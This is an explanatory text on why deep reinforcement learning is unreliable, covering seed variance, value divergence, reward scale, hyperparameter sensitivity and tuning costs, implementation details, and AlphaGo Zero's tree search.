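Batch size can decide whether an agent learns a task at all. If success is the only source of reward, a batch without a success teaches the agent nothing and only wastes time, and 64 batches of 64 attempts will contain as many successes on average as one batch of 4,096. But many tasks also have small penalties, such as the pendulum's penalty for torque, and a batch without a success then teaches the agent to avoid effort. With batches of 64, an agent on the ten-choice task gets about one success per 16 batches, and it may have stopped trying before the first one arrives. With batches of 4,096, nearly every update includes a success as well as the penalties.

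One of Irpan's colleagues saw an agent give up in this way when it was supposed to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the attempt without a penalty. Inside, penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to walk out.

Early luck also compounds. If lucky successes raise the chance of each right choice from 50% to 60%, the agent succeeds once in 165 attempts instead of once in 1,024. At 70% it succeeds once in 35. If the chance drifts down to 40%, it succeeds once in about 9,500 attempts. Early successes therefore give an agent many more to learn from, while an agent that falls behind has almost none. Irpan suspects this is why seeds matter so much. An agent that doesn't find good examples in time increasingly predicts that anything new will fail.

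### Value estimates that grow without limit

Bootstrapping, or training value estimates on other estimates, can make training fail even when there is nothing to explore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). An agent moves from situation A to situation B. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both situations is zero. The agent uses a single weight, w, to estimate the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. Neural networks similarly share weights between situations, because most tasks have far too many situations for each to have its own weight.

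After a step from A to B, the algorithm moves A's estimate towards the reward, which is zero, plus the discounted estimate for B:

new w = w + step size × (γ × 2w − w)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, this becomes

new w = w + 0.1 × 0.98w = 1.098w

Suppose w starts at 10, so that the agent values A at 10 and B at 20. A leads to B, whose estimated value after discounting is almost 20, so the update raises w to 10.98. But this also raises the estimate for B to 21.96, which makes A look even more undervalued than before. After 50 updates w is about 1,070, and after 100 it is about 115,000. This growth happens at any discount factor above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

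The estimates grow because the agent trains only on the step into B, not on the step that follows. If the attempt ends after B with no further reward, training on that last step would pull the estimate for B towards zero and multiply w by 0.6. One update on each step would then multiply w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so w would shrink towards the correct value. An agent that learns only from its current behaviour trains on both steps equally often. But many algorithms are off-policy, meaning they learn about one policy from experience that a different policy collected, often an older version of the same agent. Reusing old data reduces the amount of new experience they need, but they may train on the two steps in the wrong proportions.

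Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, use the name "deadly triad" for the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation, which here means estimating values with shared weights. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, such results led most researchers for some time to avoid neural networks in favour of linear formulas, which have better guarantees. The book adds that on-policy learning, which uses only the current policy's data, generally converges better but can also diverge.

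DQN combined all three ingredients and still learned to play Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With the plainest version of the algorithm, 61% of runs produced estimates above 100 at some point, often above a million. But no estimate grew without bound, and most returned to plausible values. If the two-state example has a second adjustable weight, its estimates also shoot up at first, but the extra weight then lets the algorithm correct them. Networks have many weights, which may be why their estimates usually don't grow without bound. However, larger networks produced impossible values more often in these experiments.

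The most effective remedy was a target network, a copy of the value network that the algorithm uses to compute its targets and updates only occasionally. Raising one estimate then doesn't immediately raise its own target. The weight can still grow each time the copy is updated, however. In the two-state example, with the copy frozen at w = 10, the working weight settles at 19.8. The algorithm then updates the copy, and the next round ends at about 39. Another remedy, double Q-learning, corrects for overestimation. An algorithm that builds its targets from the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to set them too high, so double Q-learning chooses the action with one network and evaluates it with another. Using this correction without a stabilizing target network still left 33% of runs with impossible values.

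In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) addressed the cause of divergence more directly by asking when an update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error in the estimates. They designed an algorithm around that condition, and it trained stably on standard simulated robots without target networks or multiple value networks. It performed near or above the best methods of the time. Better algorithms can therefore reduce divergence without anyone adjusting them for each task.

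### The size of the reward

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, since it multiplies every return by ten too. It does make the advantages and the errors in the value estimates ten times larger, and the gradients grow with them. For an algorithm that takes plain gradient steps, this has the same effect on the policy as a tenfold increase in the learning rate. Widely used optimizers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which removes much of the effect. But the scale of the rewards still changes the effect of a fixed limit on gradient size or a fixed bonus for random behaviour.

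The size of the return can differ about tenfold between versions of the pendulum task. Under Farama's reward formula, a rod that hangs still for 200 steps has a discounted return of about −855 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the reward is instead 0 or 1 per step, the return over the same period can't exceed 87. A value network whose first guesses are close to zero may therefore start with errors about ten times larger in the first version than in the second.

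In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested how the scale of rewards affects DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control. On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. A factor of 1 or 10 often worked well, while several earlier papers had used 0.1. The effects varied between tasks and changed when they added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. They recommended tuning the reward scale whenever researchers compare other algorithms with DDPG.

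Van Hasselt and colleagues limited Atari rewards to between −1 and 1, which avoids this tuning, but an agent trained that way can't tell a small reward from a large one.

### Networks that stop learning

Targets stay fixed in supervised learning, but in RL they shift whenever the value estimates or the policy change. The observations also shift as the agent reaches new parts of the task. Networks that train for a long time on shifting targets can gradually get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a related problem, primacy bias, a network fits its earliest experience so closely that it can't make good use of better experience later.

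A large update can disable a ReLU, a common type of network unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The update can shift the unit's weights so far that the sum is negative in every situation the agent meets. The unit then always outputs zero, and the gradient for its weights is zero too, so further training can't revive it unless its inputs change. Large errors make such updates more likely, so a badly scaled reward or a value estimate that briefly rises into the millions may do damage that remains after the estimate has recovered.

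Primacy bias makes it harder to use data efficiently. Popov and colleagues' robot arm learned to stack bricks much sooner when the algorithm made 40 updates per step instead of one. But making many updates on a small store of early attempts also gives the network more opportunity to overfit to them. Researchers have had some success with periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored experience, so that the reset weights can relearn from it quickly. They then have to choose which layers to reset and how often.

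### Different results from the same algorithm

By the time Irpan published his pendulum runs, Henderson and colleagues had measured how much results could vary on two standard simulated-robot tasks, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In one experiment, they trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The curves differed enough (p = 0.0016) that they appeared to come from different algorithms.

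A random division would produce a difference that large only about once in 600 tries, so this split shows that averages of five runs can mislead badly, but not that they usually do. Many published averages used even fewer runs. Henderson and colleagues found papers that used only three, and one that reported only the best two or three.

They also compared three public implementations of DDPG, using the same network sizes and, as far as possible, the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the average returns were 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. With five runs each, chance could partly explain the difference between neighbouring results, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the highest and lowest. The programs differed in details that published papers often omit. A researcher who reimplements an algorithm from its paper may therefore get a much weaker version, even if they follow the paper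 exactly.

Changing the size of the policy network had an even larger effect on PPO. The average return on HalfCheetah was 2,201 with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The same change made little difference to the original TRPO code, which had returns of 1,939 and 1,791. Henderson and colleagues found that each PPO update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much as the smaller one's, by a standard measure of the difference between policies. These updates were probably big enough to ruin the policy, and with it the data for the next update. A larger network is not inherently worse at this task, and the team suggested that a different clipping threshold or learning rate might have compensated.

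### A hundred runs per task

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used far more runs to measure the role of luck. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC, a popular off-policy algorithm, on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds for each algorithm on each task. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps, and each SAC run lasted one million. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training, so learning later lowered the score. They measured variation as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, divided by the range of possible scores, or by the observed range where the limits were unknown.

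For comparison, they trained supervised networks 100 times each on three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and locating objects in images. The largest gap in any of these experiments was 5%, and no run collapsed. For PPO, the average gap was 29% on the 21 tasks used to compare algorithms. On a task where a simulated walker only has to stand, some PPO runs scored around 200 out of 1,000 and others around 900.

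In the study's own version of the pendulum task, 30% of the PPO runs failed. This matches Irpan's rate, although the algorithm and the reward were different and the match may be a coincidence. The scores formed two clusters, as one would expect if early luck compounds. The usual summary, an average plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't include the cluster of failures. Across all tasks and both algorithms, only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve.

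The comparison with supervised learning probably overstates the difference somewhat. The three supervised tasks are familiar benchmarks with well-known good settings, whereas PPO used one configuration for all 59 control tasks. Better settings for each task might have made its results more consistent, but finding them would have taken more tuning. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran only one copy of the simulator at a time, to resemble learning on a real robot. PPO normally collects data from several copies at once, which gives it more varied batches.

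### What newer methods have improved

Tanaka and Mahmood also tested whether some newer techniques make training more reliable. Normalizing the signals inside PPO's networks generally reduced the variation between runs or improved the typical score. The same changes did little for SAC and sometimes made it less consistent. They kept the original hyperparameters throughout, so SAC might have benefited more with different ones.

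A different kind of algorithm, TD-MPC, did better. It learns a model of how the environment responds, uses the model to plan a few steps ahead, and estimates the rewards after that with a value function. The table compares it with its successor, TD-MPC2, and the two older algorithms. The scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over 48 tasks. The gaps are averaged over the 21 tasks where each algorithm's best runs made reasonable progress.

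| Algorithm | Steps per run | 5th percentile run | Median run | Gap between 5th and 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 21% | 29% | 29% |
| SAC | 1 million | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 34% | 40% | 12% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 33% | 41% | 18% |

On average, even an unlucky TD-MPC run beat a typical PPO run, with a twentieth of the experience. But TD-MPC's variation was still more than twice the highest figure for supervised learning. On 17 of the 48 tasks, even its 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. Some of those tasks may need more than 500,000 steps, but making learning steadier can't help much if the agent never finds behavior worth learning.

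An algorithm can score higher without being much more reliable. Rainbow adds several improvements to DQN, including double Q-learning. In 100 runs on each of five Atari games, Rainbow's median score was 57% of the maximum, against 23% for DQN. Its unlucky runs beat DQN's lucky ones on average, but the gap between its lucky and unlucky runs was 14%, only slightly smaller than DQN's 17%.

Poor exploration has proved harder to fix than divergence. Researchers have proposed rewarding agents for curiosity or for visiting unfamiliar situations, and some of these ideas date from the 1980s or earlier. In 2018, Irpan knew of none that worked consistently across environments. Such rewards can also do little about the huge number of possible sequences of choices in a long task, unless they happen to lead the agent towards the right one.

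Many of the remedies also add new settings. In an undated letter, *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng praised techniques such as double Q-learning and gradually updated target networks, but found the hyperparameters they add very hard to tune. He recalled that supervised deep learning had been as finicky a decade earlier, before better optimizers, network designs and default settings made it more robust. RL has made some of the same progress, but even TD-MPC, the most consistent algorithm in Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison, came with a separate learning rate and batch size for tasks with a simulated dog.

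## How sensitive results are to hyperparameters, and what tuning costs

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, has three hyperparameters: a learning rate, a discount factor and the share of actions to take at random. Adkins and colleagues counted 16 for DQN, 24 for PPO, 25 for Rainbow and 34 for Agent57, an Atari-playing algorithm from 2020. These numbers alone don't show how hard an algorithm is to use, because some hyperparameters may work at the same value on every task. DreamerV3, for example, has 41, but its developers meant it to run with one configuration on many tasks. The difficulty depends on how much a wrong value lowers performance and whether the right value changes from task to task.

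### What goes wrong at each extreme

The learning rate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a value estimate is one weight times one observation x. A plain gradient step on the squared error then multiplies the error by

1 − learning rate × x²

With an observation of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error shrinks by 10% per step. With a learning rate of 0.001, it takes about 700 steps to halve. If a designer changes the units so that the same observation equals 5, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the error by −1.5 at each step, and the estimate overshoots further each time. The right learning rate thus depends on a choice of units that has nothing to do with the task. Optimizers such as Adam soften this effect, but Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) still found in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that rescaling the observations to a standard size was crucial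 on four of five simulated robots.

Many versions of PPO have one learning rate for the policy and another for the value function. If the value function learns too slowly, the algorithm compares the results of actions with outdated predictions, so ordinary results look unusually good or bad. If the policy learns too fast, it can get worse and then collect poor data for its own training.

An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to late rewards, but raising the factor makes values harder to estimate, because each return then includes randomness from more steps, roughly ten times as many at 0.999 as at 0.99.

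The entropy bonus pays the agent for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps exploring. If the bonus is too small, the policy may settle on the first thing that works. If it is too large, the agent earns more from randomness than from the task. Take a single choice between two actions, one of which earns 0.1 more than the other. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy picks the better action with probability

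1 / (1 + e^(−0.1/τ))

This is over 99.9% when τ is 0.01, 73% when τ is 0.1, and 52% when τ is 1. Only the ratio of the rewards to τ matters, so a bonus that suits one task's rewards can outweigh the rewards in another.

Larger batches average out more of the chance variation between attempts, but they allow fewer updates for the same amount of experience. Going from 64 attempts per batch to 4,096 cuts the noise in each update by a factor of 8 and the number of updates by a factor of 64. Less noisy updates can usually support a higher learning rate, so people may have to tune batch size and learning rate together.

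The return-mixing parameter, usually written λ, controls how many steps of reward the agent counts when it judges an action. The agent can estimate an action's return by adding up the rewards of the next n steps and using the value function to estimate the rest. The algorithm averages these estimates over all n, weighting each by (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The average n is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. A low λ makes the result more sensitive to errors in the value function, while a high λ adds noise from the rewards of many later steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that 0.9 worked well on all five of their robots, and that tuning λ for each one brought at most modest gains.

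### A measure of sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues wanted to know how much of an algorithm's performance comes from tuning it separately for each environment. They first had to put returns on a common scale, because a good PPO agent averages about 2,300 on HalfCheetah and about 33 on a simulated swimmer. For each environment, they set the 5th percentile of all observed results to 0 and the 95th to 1. They then defined

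sensitivity = (average score when tuned per environment) − (average score of the best single setting)

The table works through this with invented numbers.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Setting B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Best setting for each environment | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

Someone who has to use one setting for every task would choose B, so the sensitivity is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. An algorithm that performs equally badly with every setting has a sensitivity of zero, so the measure means little without the tuned score.

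They applied the measure to PPO on five simulated robots. They tried five values each for the policy's learning rate, the value function's learning rate, the entropy bonus and λ, which makes 625 settings. They tested each setting with plain PPO and with six versions that normalize some quantity, and ran every combination 200 times on each robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

None of the six versions both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity, although in theory normalization should make tuning easier. If advantages always have a similar size, for example, one entropy bonus should suit many tasks. All three ways of normalizing advantages raised the tuned score, but they also raised sensitivity. In two of them, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score, so their best single setting did worse than plain PPO's. A researcher who tuned each environment separately would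 have reported these two as improvements. Normalizing observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. It had little effect on performance, unlike in the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who used a different simulator and different base settings.

For plain PPO, the paper lists one setting per robot, evidently the best that the search found:

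| Robot | λ | Entropy bonus | Policy learning rate | Value learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The best setting was different for every robot. Hopper and Walker2d, which both move on legs, differ a hundredfold in the entropy bonus and tenfold in the policy's learning rate. The table may exaggerate these differences, because a neighbouring setting could have done nearly as well. But it may also understate how much settings vary between tasks, because these five tasks are far more alike than a robot and a video game, and the search covered only four of PPO's 24 hyperparameters. The measure of sensitivity also depends on which environments researchers include. Adding a few easy ones,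 where every setting works, can make an algorithm look less sensitive.

Two equally sensitive algorithms can require different amounts of work if one has a single hyperparameter that needs tuning and the other has a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also defined effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters that someone must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, with the rest fixed at their values in the best single setting. In the invented example, the fully tuned score is 0.80, so the target is 0.76. If tuning the learning rate alone gives 0.72 and tuning it together with λ gives 0.77, the dimensionality is 2.

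For plain PPO, λ was the most valuable hyperparameter to tune, followed by the entropy bonus and the value function's learning rate. For two of the versions that normalize advantages, the value function's learning rate was the most valuable. Some versions gained almost nothing from tuning more than three hyperparameters, while others improved with each additional one. Changing the algorithm can therefore change which hyperparameters are most worth tuning, and experience with the old version may not help much with the new one.

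### Settings hidden in the code

Published lists of hyperparameters leave out many choices that programmers make when coding an algorithm. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified nine choices that the PPO paper barely mentions or omits but that a standard PPO program includes. For instance, the program scales and limits the rewards, starts the network with specially chosen weights, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate during training. They removed these additions from PPO and added similar ones to TRPO, PPO's predecessor. They tuned each version and trained at least 80 agents for each average return they reported.

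| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Much of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO came from code added around the algorithm. On Walker2d, these additions raised PPO's return by 557, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed the return by at most 242. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO.

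In the last row, PPO without its clip came close to ordinary PPO on two robots and scored 13% lower on the third, whereas Schulman and colleagues found that it did worse than random. The search chose policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower for the version without the clip. The clip and a low learning rate both keep updates small, so the clip's main benefit may be that it makes a wider range of learning rates usable. The comparison slightly favours the version without the clip, because the search could also choose which additions to combine with it.

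Andrychowicz and colleagues put more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents. When they picked all the choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing. This is unsurprising, because if each of 50 choices had an independent 10% chance of ruining training, only about one random combination in 200 would work. They therefore started from a good configuration and varied one group of related choices at a time.

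Papers rarely mentioned one of the most important choices, the size of the initial weights in the policy's last layer. Making them smaller improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. The agent then starts with gentle movements that hardly depend on what it observes, which should help avoid failures like that of Irpan's spinning robot arm. The researchers recommend this for all tasks, so it could become a default that nobody has to tune. By contrast, normalizing the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but did significant harm on Walker2d, and the researchers weren't sure why.

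Results also depend on how the code connecting the agent to its environment handles time limits. The pendulum program stops each attempt after 200 steps, although the rod could keep swinging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the treatment of such time limits the most consequential implementation detail. If the agent would keep losing 1 point per step, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted future rewards after the last step total −100. Code that treats the time limit as a real ending uses 0 instead, and bootstrapping spreads the error to the value estimates for earlier steps.

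In Atari games with several lives, a program can end an attempt when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. Castro (2025) showed in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that this choice can have a large effect on DQN's scores. Two popular libraries use one rule by default and two others use the opposite, so researchers can get different results from the same algorithm without deliberately changing anything.

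Papers often omit even the ordinary hyperparameters. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that applied deep RL to cybersecurity and found that 21 reported no hyperparameters and another 24 reported only some. Anyone who wants to build on those results may have to repeat the tuning.

### The case that tuning is easy

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. Eimer (2023) summarized it in slides with the same title as "Tuning RL hyperparameters is easy".

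One study varied up to 11 hyperparameters of PPO, DQN and SAC on tasks that ranged from the pendulum to simulated robots. Nearly all the hyperparameters mattered. In only 7 of 126 cases did the worst value give a result within one standard deviation of the result from the best value. But performance usually fell off gradually on either side of the best value, and the range of good values was fairly wide, so a search could find a good region with a few widely spaced trials and improve from there.

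They also found almost no complex interactions between hyperparameters on the pendulum and Acrobot, a similar task with two linked rods. A good value for one mostly stayed good when the others changed. If that holds generally, the enormous number of combinations matters much less, because a search can improve several settings without testing every combination.

The team then compared automated search tools with tuning by hand. The most reliable tool, DEHB, starts many settings on short training runs and continues only the promising ones. The hardest tests used three robot tasks and three games from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The developers of IDAAC, a leading algorithm for Procgen, had used 810 runs to tune it. With a budget equivalent to 64 full runs, DEHB found settings that ranked slightly better on average. It also found settings for PPO that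 beat the published ones on the robot tasks.

These results are strong evidence against tuning by hand, but they depend on the tuning tool. Random search ranked below the hand-tuned settings on both sets of tasks. Although good values were plentiful, searches also tended to pick settings that had scored well by luck. On Acrobot, where lower scores are better, DEHB's chosen settings averaged 71 on the random seed used for tuning and 341 on new seeds. Judging each setting on more seeds did not reliably solve the problem, because it made the search harder.

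### Easy to tune, hard to transfer

The results of Eimer and colleagues are compatible with those of Adkins and colleagues, though they seem to conflict. Eimer and colleagues ran a new search for each task, while Adkins and colleagues measured how much performance an algorithm loses without a search for each task. Suppose one task works well with any learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, and another with any from 0.002 to 0.02. A short search will easily find a good value for each task, because both ranges are tenfold, but an algorithm with one fixed learning rate will fail on at least one of them.

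Eimer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the differences on each task, but the most important one varied between tasks. It was the learning rate on Acrobot, the clipping threshold on the pendulum and λ in a small maze. They also note that the settings supplied with software libraries typically don't transfer well to other environments.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), researchers tuned PPO in a simple parking simulator until it could park a car in a perpendicular space. The same settings also worked for diagonal spaces but failed for parallel parking, even after the researchers adjusted the reward. PPO needed different learning rates, larger batches and longer training to do about as well on that task.

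Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, tested four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs per hyperparameter setting. Using one setting for all six tasks instead of tuning for each one lowered some scores by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best shared setting for DeepQ, a variant of DQN, did worse than random on two of the tasks, although DeepQ had looked reliable on both when tuned for them.

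Patterson and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, tuning on a few environments and using the resulting hyperparameters on the rest. Atari researchers, for example, have tuned on five games and reported results on 57. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two random tasks out of six, the ranking of the algorithms depended heavily on which two they drew. Two tasks are a small sample, but they ran each setting 100 times, far more than most researchers could.

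The two sides disagree about how much hyperparameters interact. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected strong interactions, such as between learning rate and batch size, and designed their experiments around them. Eimer and colleagues tested for interactions and found few, but only on two simple tasks, which may be unusually insensitive to hyperparameters. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026), balancing an inverted pendulum remained stable across most learning rates and discount factors, while HalfCheetah was the most sensitive of four tasks. Finding few interactions on a pendulum is therefore weak evidence that there are few on a complicated robot.

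### Tuning with a fixed dataset

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies by number of tasks, used no live interaction. The team trained 162,864 policies on 114 fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, using ten algorithms and nearly a million GPU-hours. Some of the algorithms learn from recorded rewards, and others imitate the recorded actions. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the team tried 200 settings.

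Results varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the pairs, or 83% excluding outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Testing only three settings with many seeds each may therefore give precise estimates for three settings that all perform poorly. On control tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, which supports Eimer and colleagues' view that a modest search is enough. On Atari games, however, the best score kept rising throughout the search.

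One to three hyperparameters again accounted for most of the sensitivity, and they often differed between datasets. To see how much tuning on some environments helps on others, the team took the best tenth of settings from a group of environments and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On environments outside that group, the software library's own defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and fully tuned settings 0.93. The new defaults thus gave half the improvement of full tuning, and the rest required tuning on the task itself.

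These figures may not apply to agents that learn by acting. A fixed dataset doesn't get worse when the policy does, and an agent that learns from one can't miss its first success through bad luck while exploring. Random seeds probably matter more in live training, so the 92% could be lower there. But the study shows that hyperparameters can cause trouble even when the agent doesn't explore or collect its own data.

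### The arithmetic of a sweep

The cost of a sweep, a systematic test of many settings, is

settings × seeds × environments × cost of one run

The number of settings to test grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Testing every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters takes 3⁷ = 2,187 settings, and doing the same for all 24 of PPO's would take about 282 billion. Nobody runs a sweep that large, so people either tune a few hyperparameters and leave the rest alone, or use a search tool with a fixed number of trials.

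Patterson and colleagues report how much processor time it took to tune four algorithms on six tasks. Two of the algorithms had 48 settings each and took 20 minutes per run, and the other two had 72 settings each and took two minutes. Testing every setting once on one task took 2,208 minutes, so ten runs per setting on all six tasks took 2,208 hours. Even with ten runs per setting, a researcher who tuned each task separately would have ranked the four algorithms wrongly 31% of the time on Acrobot and 19% on another task. With three runs per setting, the error rates were 47% and 54%.

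Searching for one setting to use across all six tasks took less time, because results from every task helped to identify it. With three runs per setting, the search took 662 hours. Running the chosen settings 250 times on each task took another 1,100 hours, for a total of 1,762. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, this method always ranked the algorithms correctly by overall performance, but it did not measure how well each algorithm would have done on a particular task with settings tuned for that task.

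Large sweeps are practical only when single runs are short. The 4.3 million runs by Adkins and colleagues took about 4.5 GPU-years, or roughly half a minute each. They were this fast because both the simulator and the learning algorithm ran on the GPU. If each run had taken a day, the same experiment would have needed about 12,000 GPU-years. The policies in JumpStart took an average of about six GPU-hours each, so 50 trials of one algorithm on one dataset would take around 300 GPU-hours.

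Tools such as DEHB save computation by abandoning poor settings early. This works if the settings that learn fastest also finish best, which was usually the case in Eimer and colleagues' experiments, but it risks discarding settings that start slowly and would finish well. When McFadden and colleagues trained PPO to defend a simulated computer network, agents with the library's default settings had levelled off after 2.5 million steps, but agents with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving.

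Better search tools do less to reduce the work of tuning for many environments. Fifty trials with five seeds each take 250 runs for one task, or 14,250 if each of the 57 Atari games is tuned separately. A setting that worked on all of those games would make most of the 250 runs unnecessary for the next game, but people would still have to test it there.

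## Search, self-play and other machinery built for particular games

Tuning an algorithm's settings isn't enough for some games, so researchers have had to add new parts to the algorithm. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) noted that algorithms that learned a policy or value function directly from experience, such as DQN and PPO, were still far behind the best programs at chess and Go. The best programs added tree search, and researchers built different additions for other games. If every new task needs such an invention, a company can't make progress in RL simply by buying more computing power.

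### Why Go needed search

A Go player chooses among about 250 legal moves at each turn in a game of about 150 moves, compared with about 35 legal moves and a game of about 80 in chess. Traditional chess programs search ahead and score the resulting positions with formulas that experts wrote and tuned, which take into account the pieces, the safety of the king and many other features. Nobody found a formula that worked well for Go, according to *Learning to Play*, so programs had to learn to judge positions.

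DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. The first network learned by imitating human experts and then improved through RL. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead with both networks and also ran rollouts, in which a faster, cruder policy played the game to the end to see who won.

### One search, step by step

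*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo with a simpler search. A single network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has four steps.

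**Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same from the next position, and so on. The score comes from a formula called PUCT:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search reached through this move, P is the prior, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. "Total visits" counts visits to all moves from the same position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. Here is an invented position with three legal moves, 100 visits so far and c = 1.

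| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The program selects C. It looks like the worst move, but the search has tried it only once.

**Expansion.** The simulation continues until it comes to a position that is not yet in the tree, and adds it.

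**Evaluation.** The network outputs a prior for each move from the new position and a value for the position itself. Suppose the value is −0.6 for the player choosing between A, B and C.

**Backup.** The program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates the averages. C now has two visits and an average value of −0.4, so its score falls to −0.07. The next simulation tries B.

After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts. A move can't easily collect many visits by luck, because its average has to stay high as the search keeps testing it.

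### The search as a teacher

The network in the example gave A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the search stopped after the simulation just described, the visits would be split 79%, 19% and 2%. AlphaGo Zero treats the second set of numbers as a correction to the first. It plays games against itself, storing the visit shares π for every position and the final result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities p and its value v to reduce

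loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log p + a small penalty on large weights

The better network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches provide better targets.

The middle term has the same form as the loss for pretraining on text. A policy-gradient algorithm has to assign credit among 150 moves based on one win or loss, while AlphaGo Zero gets a separate target for each move. Silver and colleagues reported smooth learning, without the oscillations that earlier work had led them to expect. The method requires a lot of computation. In its first three days of training, the program played 4.9 million games. At 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, that comes to roughly a trillion simulations.

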